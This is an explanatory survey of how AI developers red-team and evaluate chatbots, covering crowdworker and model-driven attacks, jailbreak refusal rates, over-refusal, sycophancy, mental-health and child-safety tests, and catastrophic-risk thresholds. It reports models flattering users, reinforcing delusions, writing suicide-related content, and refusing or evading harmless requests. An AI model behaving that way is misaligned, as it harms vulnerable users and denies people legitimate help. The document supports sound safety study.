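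Other crowdworkers judged the replies against each objective. Google used their labels to train LaMDA to score its own draft replies for safety, and LaMDA discarded drafts that scored too low. The written objectives therefore determined what the attackers aimed at, what the judges looked for and what the model learned. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues also found that increasing a model's size improved its conversation more than its safety, so Google could not rely on size alone to make the model safe.

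Anthropic started from a broader goal, an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote roughly 50 test cases for each of the three words and a similar number for other situations. Each case paired a better reply with a worse one to test whether the model preferred the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 still gives the same phrase as the aim of training, and distinguishes "helpful, honest, and harmless" versions of the model from "helpful-only" versions that lack harmlessness training.

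The word "harmless" gives red teamers very little guidance on what to attack. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an Anthropic study, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make a model behave badly in open-ended conversation, and let them choose the subject and the type of harm. At each turn, the model offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. The study produced 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic released as a public dataset. The workers' choices also served as training data on what harmful replies look like.

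The study compared three sizes of model, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the numerical settings that a model learns in training), and four ways of making them safer or leaving them alone:

- A plain language model had no safety measures.
- A prompted model received written examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- A rejection-sampling model produced 16 replies and kept the ones that a second model scored as least harmful.
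- A model trained by reinforcement learning had learned from human preferences.

Only models trained with reinforcement learning became clearly harder to attack as they got larger. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, but Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues noticed that they often stayed harmless by being evasive. Over-refusal was therefore already visible in 2022.

The open brief also had drawbacks. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset reflects the ideas of a smaller group than its size suggests. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, which is unsurprising given that nobody had defined the harm in advance.

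In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind replaced human attackers with a language model. The model wrote 500,000 questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. Having crowdworkers read through that many conversations would have been expensive. Even without special training, the model writing the questions drew an offensive reply about 3.7% of the time, or more than 18,000 times.

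When Perez, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the questioning model for each offensive reply, more than 40% of its questions drew one. But most of its questions became variations on one theme, so a high success rate may come from one fault found thousands of times. This approach also finds only what its classifier can recognise. The researchers adapted the method to look for other problems, including leaked training text, invented or real contact details, and differences in how the chatbot spoke about groups of people.

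DeepMind came closest to testing a document line by line in its work on Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) splits good conduct into 23 rules, including rules against threats, hateful remarks, medical advice and pretending to be human. Each tester received one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it. Judges then decided whether Sparrow had broken that rule, which is easier than deciding whether a reply is "harmful".

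Sparrow broke the assigned rule in 8% of these conversations, and the earlier model DeepMind built it on did so about three times as often. With this design, a failure immediately shows which rule needs work. But some faults don't appear in single conversations. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues found that Sparrow could show bias across many answers while following its rules in each one.

Red teaming had become a large project by the time Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes three risk categories: illicit and criminal activities, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified advice, such as medical or legal guidance. More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They combined the categories with different styles of attack, and Meta retrained the model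 between rounds.

Meta measured progress by how many prompts per hour a tester could find that drew a violating reply. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. Unlike the percentage of violating replies to a fixed set of prompts, the rate reflects the attacker's effort, which probably matters most to someone deciding whether an attack is worth trying. But it also depends on the testers, and would fall if they got tired or ran out of ideas, even if the model were no safer.

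### From single refusals to long conversations

The simplest test based on these studies sends the model one forbidden request and checks that it refuses. The test is no longer very informative because the best models pass nearly every time, which leaves almost no room for measurable improvement. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of such requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. The next Opus model scored 99.78%, and *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on LessWrong, called the test saturated.

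Developers responded with harder questions. In February 2026, Anthropic added experimental tests to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, with harder versions of both the harmful and the harmless requests. By then, OpenAI had replaced its standard tests with "Production Benchmarks", which it builds from difficult conversations that resemble real ones.

Developers also responded by testing longer conversations. Meta had already found with Llama 2 that models were more likely to give unsafe replies over several turns than in response to one prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic reported with Claude Sonnet 5 that it had updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with attackers' behavior. Such updates are necessary, but they mean that new scores can't be compared with older ones.

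OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, describes tests on violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation can. The model is supposed to detect the risk and de-escalate. OpenAI also ran these tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, since a person may plan something over weeks. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on all of these tests.

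Testers began to measure refusals of harmless requests because models could score well on the first tests by refusing too much. Llama 2's developers found that it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but a much larger share of harmless requests that contained suspicious words. According to the *LessWrong* commentary, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1, even though its score on harmful requests had become almost perfect. Its mistakes mostly involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, which students, journalists and aid workers also ask about.

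### Safe completions

OpenAI introduced safe completions, its latest approach to safety training, with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Previously, the model learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. That works poorly when the same words could come from a criminal or a victim. For example, a fraudster and a pensioner's daughter might both ask why fake bank messages fool people.

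*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the training. The reward now depends on the model's answer, regardless of who is asking. Answers that violate policy are penalized, with larger penalties for more serious violations. Among the other answers, more helpful ones get a higher reward. The model therefore learns to explain the warning signs of a fake bank message without writing one that a fraudster could send. If it can't safely give any useful help, it should say so and suggest an alternative.

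In experiments, this training improved safety most on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and the remaining failures were less severe. The lower severity matters because a model trained to either answer or refuse does the most damage when it mistakes a harmful request for a safe one and answers in full.

OpenAI's main measure in the Astra card, the "safe completion rate", checks only that the model's response and actions aren't disallowed. A curt refusal would pass, so the rate alone doesn't show that a model has learned to give safe and useful answers. OpenAI measures helpfulness on legitimate requests separately and plots the two together.

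According to OpenAI, Astra achieved a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, doing better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests and less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats. By contrast, OpenAI warns that some of the high scores against jailbreaks for GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the new models, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

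### The results of 2026

OpenAI reports that Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all its tests of prohibited content, including those in which the model takes actions. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which followed on 22 September, performed about as well as the models they replaced. GPT-6 Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor on extremism, and Luna did slightly worse than its own on sexual content involving minors, but OpenAI found neither difference statistically significant.

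Small test sets can make such differences hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives scores for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol and the model it replaced, both without the extra safeguards OpenAI adds to the finished product.

| Category | Previous ChatGPT model (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 96.7% | 95.9% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 98.7% | 99.7% |
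| Extremism | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Hate | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Gore | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.9% | 92.2% |

OpenAI treats only the declines in the gore and sexual content scores as statistically significant. Every extremism score on the card is consistent with a test of 53 conversations. If the test used 53 conversations, the fall in the extremism score from 94.3% to 90.6% means five failures instead of three, which is too small a difference to show whether the model got worse.

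OpenAI relies on an extra filter to stop graphic sexual material from reaching users. The filter may work well, but the 91.4% was measured without it. The whole set is also harder than ordinary use, because OpenAI built it around cases its existing models had handled badly.

The August card was also the first in which OpenAI reported separate tests for users under 18. These tests have an unusually clear origin in the Model Spec, which contains principles for teenagers. OpenAI turned those principles into stricter provisions in its safety policies, and the tests measure whether the model follows those provisions. On age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, the score rose from 72.5% with the June model to 86.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called this a gain but also said it had observed no statistically significant differences, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Astra then did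 better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories.

Astra's most striking results are on jailbreaks. OpenAI had attacking models write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models, then tested whether the new models refused them. On requests in OpenAI's severe violence category, Astra refused 98.3% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 90.5% and Luna 89.3%, compared with 48.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On moderate violence, Astra refused 94.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 21.6%.

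These gaps exaggerate the progress, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat the older models. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker whose work it had kept out of the training data. It also ran adaptive attacks over several turns, and Astra again did better than its predecessors. The improvement is probably real, but the size of the drop in successful attacks is a poor guide to how a new attacker would fare.

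In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 across its tests of policy compliance, child safety and bias. Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released a month earlier, Anthropic acknowledged that there was room for improvement in some areas of child safety and that responses in conversations about suicide were worse.

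Anthropic says it largely dealt with both problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's own app. This is quick and presumably works well for people who use that app. Businesses that build their own products on the same model write their own instructions, so they may not benefit until Anthropic changes the training, which the company says it is working on.

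The published findings for Gemini 4 Argon are harder to assess, because a company that can choose between two older models for comparison can usually find one that makes the new model look good. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Google reports that Argon is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at not producing child abuse material and other forbidden content. But he complains that Google compares Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro and sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that Argon does better every time.

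### Scores that cannot be compared

Claude Opus 4.5's 99.78% for harmless responses and GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5% for gore cannot be compared to judge which model is safer. Anthropic's score covers many kinds of harmful request, most of which its models already refused reliably, while OpenAI's covers only gore and uses conversations chosen because earlier models had failed on them. The two companies also have different rules about what a model may write.

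Google's figures can't be compared with either of them. The content-safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* are percentage-point changes from an earlier model, and they come from automated tests, not human red teaming. Without the earlier model's score, readers can't tell whether a two-point decline took a model from 99% to 97%, which triples its failures, or from 60% to 58%, which hardly changes them.

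Even a single company's scores can be hard to compare over time. OpenAI cautions readers against comparing figures from different cards because it changes its policies, graders and test sets. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the appendix to the Claude Mythos Preview card, gives an overall harmless response rate of 97.84%, about 1.4 points below Opus 4.6, which would make the failure rate nearly three times as high. Some of the decline may come from new questions, because Anthropic also added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated self-harm from disordered eating, and merged two child-safety tests into one.

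The best comparisons are therefore between models in the same table, though the settings still matter. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use ChatGPT that way, and used the highest settings only to measure capabilities.

These scores don't measure how often an ordinary user will see prohibited content. In March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted a way to estimate this before release, using de-identified conversations with an earlier model. In *GPT-5.6*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomes the move towards real traffic. He doesn't much mind if someone can jailbreak a model into hateful statements, as long as such statements are rare in practice. This seems right for insults, but it is a poor rule for rare but catastrophic harms and for child sexual abuse material, where a single successful request can injure a real child.

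### Testing for child sexual abuse material

All five developers in the first table prohibit child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but this prohibition is among the hardest to test. Red teamers test most other rules by asking the model for prohibited content and checking whether it produces it. In the United States, intentionally generating CSAM with an AI system is a crime, even if the purpose is to make the system safer.

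*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes who may possess, train on or generate child sexual abuse material, mainly under US law and for realistic images. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and similar reporting hotlines may hold the material and use it to train detection software, but they may not generate more to test a model. Law enforcement agencies may do all three, though they often lack the money or expertise. Developers generally may not possess, train on or generate it. They can obtain hashes (digital fingerprints of known images) and in limited cases may use data derived from abuse images they find on their own platforms.

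The restrictions affect almost every method described so far. There is no standard set of abuse images for benchmarks, and researchers can't publish successful attacks for others to repeat. Even where testing is lawful, it can traumatise the people who do it. Kale and colleagues consider the restrictions ethical and necessary, but argue that AI safety researchers mostly assume access to data and outputs that child-safety researchers can't have.

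The need for better tests has become more pressing. The National Center received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024 combined. These counts don't directly measure the growth of abuse, because changes in how companies detect and report material can also affect them. But they do show how many reports investigators have to sort through while looking for children who are in danger now.

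Some developers avoid direct tests, while others test a lawful substitute. The substitute is useful because a model may be able to create abuse images without having trained on any, by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this kind of combination with harmless subjects. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and, separately, pictures of people in glasses. The models could then produce pictures of blond people wearing glasses, although the training data contained none.

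A related study by Cretu and colleagues, which Kale and colleagues cite, used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. Image models could still generate children wearing glasses after the researchers had removed 94% of the images of children from the training data. This suggests that an imperfect clean-up of the data may not be enough. The evidence is indirect, because nobody knows exactly how well a model's behaviour with glasses predicts its behaviour with the real material, and the law forbids testing this directly.

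Language models are somewhat easier to test than image models. The main US statutes on child pornography concern visual depictions, which probably explains why OpenAI can publish a text score for sexual content involving minors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.2% on deliberately difficult conversations, without the product's other safeguards. The score still shows that a model doesn't always follow a rule, even one that everyone agrees on.

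Developers can test so little before release that they rely heavily on detection afterwards. Anthropic compares the hashes of images that users upload with databases of known CSAM. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes the same practice, and also the use of a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for material that has no hash yet. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* lists a built-in CSAM filter that business customers can't adjust, but warns that determined attackers may still succeed with jailbreaks.

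Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for detecting new child sexual abuse material (CSAM), with Thorn's and Google's accounting for most disclosed use. Outsiders can't legally assemble a test set, so the sellers face little pressure to publish how often their tools miss such material. The article proposes model cards for these classifiers, with separate results for photographs and AI-generated images. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a model card for a CSAM image classifier.

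Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let vetted institutions test models for CSAM capabilities under secure, limited conditions. Until then, they recommend that developers work with hotlines and police, and that researchers look for protections they can build without handling CSAM. One such protection is a model that breaks down if someone retrains it to combine children with sexual content. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because offenders can retrain them on their own computers, beyond the developer's filters and account checks.

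In November 2025 the UK government proposed a change to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check whether models can produce abuse images. Authorised testers could then ask a model for such images directly. The authorities would still have to decide whom to authorise, how to protect the testers, and what to do with any images a model produces.

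## Harm to users in ordinary conversations

A chatbot can also harm people who aren't trying to misuse it. Someone with chest pain may ask whether seeing a doctor can wait until Monday and get a confident wrong answer. Someone who believes his neighbours are sending him messages through the radio may get replies that support this belief. These harms can happen without a jailbreak, and a refusal often wouldn't help the user. To test for them, red teamers have to play ordinary people, some of them unwell, instead of attackers.

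### What OpenAI listed in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI named two of these harms, hallucination and overreliance, in GPT-4's system card in March 2023. A model hallucinates when it presents false or nonsensical content as fact. Overreliance means that people trust a model too much and stop checking it. OpenAI saw that as a model becomes more accurate, people check it less, so its remaining errors can do more damage.

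OpenAI published scores only for hallucination. Its tests drew partly on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world. Overreliance is harder to score because it depends on the user's habits, which a tester can't see in the model's reply.

In August 2024, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the risks covered in its GPT-4o system card. Some early users had talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and one told it that this was their last day together. OpenAI said emotional reliance needed more study, and published a test for it 14 months later.

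### The GPT-4o update and the lawsuits

Sycophancy is flattery or agreement that ignores whether the user is right. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. The model praised bad ideas, and OpenAI said it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it before release. The automated tests it ran had good results, and people in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later concluded that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed to the sycophancy, since people often give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them.

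In August 2025, OpenAI published a sycophancy score in the GPT-5 system card. The score, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, and early measurements in live use showed a similar drop. OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy had existed for months without a test, and the company built one after a public failure.

The effect of the lawsuits is harder to establish. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Other families followed, and Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that OpenAI and Google face such claims and deny them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day of the Raine lawsuit, listed emotional reliance, mental-health emergencies and sycophancy as areas the company was working on. But OpenAI had already said at GPT-5's launch, almost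 three weeks earlier, that it was developing better tests for emotional distress. The Raine lawsuit can't have started that work, though it may well have sped it up.

### The October 2025 tests

The promised tests appeared in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. More than 170 mental-health experts worked on the update. One new test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI wants the model to encourage people who treat it as a primary source of emotional support to turn to other people and professional help.

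The August version of the model gave acceptable replies in 27.3% of the mental-health cases and 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases. The October version scored 92.6% and 97.6%. These gains probably overstate the improvement in ordinary use, because the tests, like OpenAI's other difficult sets, concentrate on past failures. The share of failing replies fell by about 90% and 95% on the tests, while OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% to 80% in real traffic, depending on the topic.

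The gains did not fully carry over to other models. In November OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Instant, the next default model, scored 88.3% on mental health and 94.5% on emotional reliance, below the October model on both. The version of GPT-5.1 that reasons at length before answering scored only 68.4% on mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a partial remedy, routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

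The November results also show that scores on a new test can be unstable. OpenAI gave the August model 68.8% on emotional reliance, 18 percentage points more than it had reported a few weeks earlier.

### Simulated users

In 2026 OpenAI added tests in which another AI model plays the user, a method Anthropic also recommends. Because the simulated user reacts to each reply, a model that encourages a delusion early may face a more deluded user later. OpenAI calls these tests dynamic benchmarks and describes the simulated users as realistic but adversarial.

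The standard tests check only the final reply in a fixed conversation, while a dynamic test checks every reply the model gives. OpenAI reports results from both kinds of test for self-harm in its August card for GPT-5.6. The scores below are the percentages of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy.

| Test | ChatGPT default, May | ChatGPT default, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
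|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, final reply only | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| Self-harm, simulated user | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Mental health, simulated user | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated user | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |

Self-harm scores on the older final-reply test barely changed between June and August. In the test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly worse than the June model, a difference OpenAI calls statistically significant. OpenAI would have missed this decline if it had kept only the final-reply test.

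The 90.1% score also measures compliance per reply, so the share of conversations without a violation could be much lower. If each of ten replies in a conversation had an independent 90.1% chance of complying, about 35% of conversations would be free of violations, compared with about 71% at June's rate. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, so the real shares are likely higher.

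OpenAI says it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the new model on live users. It released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate why these results differed from the offline tests. It later reported significant improvements on self-harm for GPT-6 Astra. The simulated users may be more difficult than real ones, and OpenAI warns that these error rates don't represent average use. The offline tests also ran the model without the product's other safeguards.

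A live trial can easily miss a change in how often a rare harm occurs. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A one-week trial with 100,000 users would include about 150 such people. If the share who got a harmful reply doubled from 2% to 4%, that would mean six people instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than one billion people a week, so the same doubling across all users would mean harmful replies to about 30,000 more people every week.

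### Anthropic's and Google's tests

The form of the test made an even clearer difference in Anthropic's results. In December 2025, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in 86% of simulated conversations with several turns.

Anthropic then had Opus 4.5 continue real conversations with older Claude models that users had shared as feedback. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time. The test is hard because the model has to depart from earlier replies that appear to be its own, but it resembles a conversation that has already gone wrong. In the same kind of test for sycophancy, Anthropic's newest models corrected course in only 10% to 37% of cases. Anthropic saw a trade-off between warmth and a willingness to disagree.

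Google publishes fewer figures that can be compared with these. Its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro has no separate score for suicide, delusions or emotional reliance. Google treats factual accuracy mainly as a capability, and reported in 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on a set of short factual questions. Outside tests are more useful for directly comparing the three companies on mental health.

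### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest of these in August 2026. It simulated 157 users in more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions from eight developers. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 behaviours to look for, and automated judges scored the conversations. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

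The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, so the progress developers report is probably real, at least for users in obvious crisis.

Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated someone's situation as a practical task. A user might ask for a story about a suicide with details that match his own life, or for help with farewell letters, and the model would write them. Digital Trends reported that a friend of Transluce cofounder Sarah Schwettmann showed her fiction about suicide that Claude had written, including predictions of how Schwettmann would react. Novelists make similar requests for good reasons, so a model that refused them all would also refuse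 legitimate ones.

Transluce also compared the consumer apps with the API versions. It found that the apps showed banners pointing to crisis services but otherwise weren't generally safer. This weakens the argument that a product's extra safeguards will make up for failures found when the model is tested without them.

Other testers have ranked the models differently. In *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), mpathic, a company that sells its services to AI developers, placed Gemini 2.5 Flash among the best models in conversations about suicide risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall, and GPT-5.2 was the most consistent at avoiding harm. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), 50 clinicians designed the 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. In Transluce's tests, however, Gemini 2.5 was one of the models that often reinforced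 delusions. Both results could be right, because responding well to a suicidal user and challenging a delusion are different skills, and a model with a good overall mental-health score could still be seriously weak in one of them.

All six models that mpathic tested did worse on eating disorders, where warning signs often looked like ordinary talk about dieting, discipline or fitness.

### Users under 18

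Eating disorders are also the weakest category in OpenAI's new tests for teenagers. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the stricter teenage rules in 80.8% of difficult cases, up from 63.5% for the June model. It scored 92.1% on emotional reliance, slightly below the June model's 93.7%, and 98.7% on self-harm.

The rules for teenagers prohibit the model from engaging in romantic roleplay or presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. If a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage them to turn to a parent, teacher, counsellor or other trusted person. OpenAI also nudges teenagers to take breaks and gives parents some controls.

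All of this applies only to users who OpenAI believes may be under 18. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult gets the adult rules, so the protection depends on an age estimate that these scores don't cover. In 2025, Anthropic required users of Claude's app to be at least 18 and looked for accounts that appeared to belong to minors, so detection mattered more for Anthropic than a separate set of answers for teenagers.

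### Who decides what a good answer is

Most of the scores so far measure compliance with the developer's own policy, which clinicians helped to write, but clinicians don't always agree. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes a review in which outside experts read over 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A compliance score of 97% therefore partly measures how well the model matches one view of good practice.

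In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, which tests AI responses about mental health. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* describes its 1,215 synthetic conversations, which involve adults, teenagers aged 13 to 17, carers and clinicians. Just over half are about everyday matters, and 28.3% are emergencies. More than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists from 22 countries took part. For each conversation, two of them independently wrote criteria for judging replies, with each criterion worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points, and a third reviewed the criteria.

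A model can gain points for useful advice, empathy or a sensible question about the user's situation, and lose them for harmful content. A bare refusal would presumably score badly. OpenAI found that models had improved but still struggled to ask for the right context and judge how urgent a situation was.

OpenAI also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support, but only about the less serious conversations. It argued that users' views complement clinical guidance but can't replace it. This is reasonable for emergencies, but in everyday conversations users may know better than a psychiatrist whether an answer is patronising. The group was also small for a product used around the world.

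The bigger weakness is that OpenAI designed the benchmark, graded the answers with its own GPT-5.6 Sol and published the results. Diario TI cautions that this is not independent clinical validation. *HealthBench-Psych*, an outside benchmark from August 2026, uses graders from more than one company, which makes it easier to detect a grader that favours its maker's models. But its conversations come from HealthBench, an older OpenAI benchmark.

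### Health advice and false information

HealthBench tests medical answers more generally. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors helped create 5,000 scenarios in 49 languages, with 48,000 grading criteria. OpenAI found that the automated grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other.

Long answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the main test, a model loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains as much for every 500 below. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, which raised its score from 52.1 to 55.0 out of 100. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 51.4 after a much smaller adjustment, so about two-thirds of the reported 3.6-point gain comes from shorter answers. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians,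 the score rose from 38.4 to 54.0. This improvement is more convincing because it was about the same without the adjustment.

A good average score on HealthBench is weak evidence that a model responds well to users in a mental-health crisis. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a paper in BMJ Mental Health, identifies 332 conversations about mental health in the benchmark. More than a quarter of these concern postpartum depression, while 4.5% (about 15) concern suicidal crisis and 0.9% (three) concern psychosis. A model could fail all 18 crisis and psychosis conversations with almost no effect on its overall score.

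When doctors graded chatbots' answers themselves, they still found many bad ones. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) summarises a study led by Rachel Draelos in which 16 physicians assessed answers to 222 questions written to resemble those of real patients. They rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic, and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. Newer models may do better. In August 2026, a review of 119 papers on the mental-health harms of chatbots concluded that nobody yet knows how often hallucination or sycophancy occurs in actual use, or how much it affects people.

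OpenAI now tests for hallucination with three sets of difficult prompts. The first contains ordinary questions that depend heavily on facts, and the second contains medical, legal and financial questions. The third uses conversations that users had flagged as containing errors, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023. A grading model with web access checks the claims in each answer. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets.

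Counting false claims won't catch every misleading answer. In mpathic's tests, models sometimes left users with a worse understanding without stating anything false, by giving one side of a question or sounding too certain. Over several turns, they could amplify a user's flawed reasoning. OpenAI's August card also has no test of whether people check what they read. If OpenAI's 2023 warning was right, users will check less as errors become rarer, and the remaining medical and financial mistakes will be more likely to go unnoticed.

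## Weapons and cyberattacks

A chatbot that encourages delusions harms one user at a time, so developers can measure progress by how often it happens. But a single user who built a biological weapon or attacked a power grid might harm thousands of people, so a low average failure rate offers little reassurance. Developers therefore try to work out in advance how capable a model would have to be to make such an attack plausible, and they set that level as a capability threshold in their safety frameworks.

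OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks an ability if it can trace and measure a plausible path to harm on that scale. The harm must also have been impossible with older tools, such as those of 2021, and be either immediate or irremediable. The areas that currently qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

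### The thresholds side by side

The table summarises OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy as rewritten in February 2026, version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. Meta has since updated and renamed its framework.

| Level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws |
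| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a threat without human help | Unaided, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or runs novel attacks on hardened targets from a stated goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Helps individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain known weapons | No separate level |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Helps moderately resourced groups obtain new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | No separate level |
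| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Meta, High | Brings a catastrophic scenario significantly closer without enabling it | The same |
| Meta, Critical | Uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | The same |

OpenAI and Anthropic both set a lower level for models that could help an amateur make a known weapon and a higher level for models that could help an expert make a new one. Google DeepMind also has Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that it monitors but does not class as critical. Meta classes a model as Critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a threat, so a model that only matched what a rival's model already offered might never qualify.

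Each level also has its own requirements. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and during the development of a Critical one. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would keep a High model in-house until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a Critical one.

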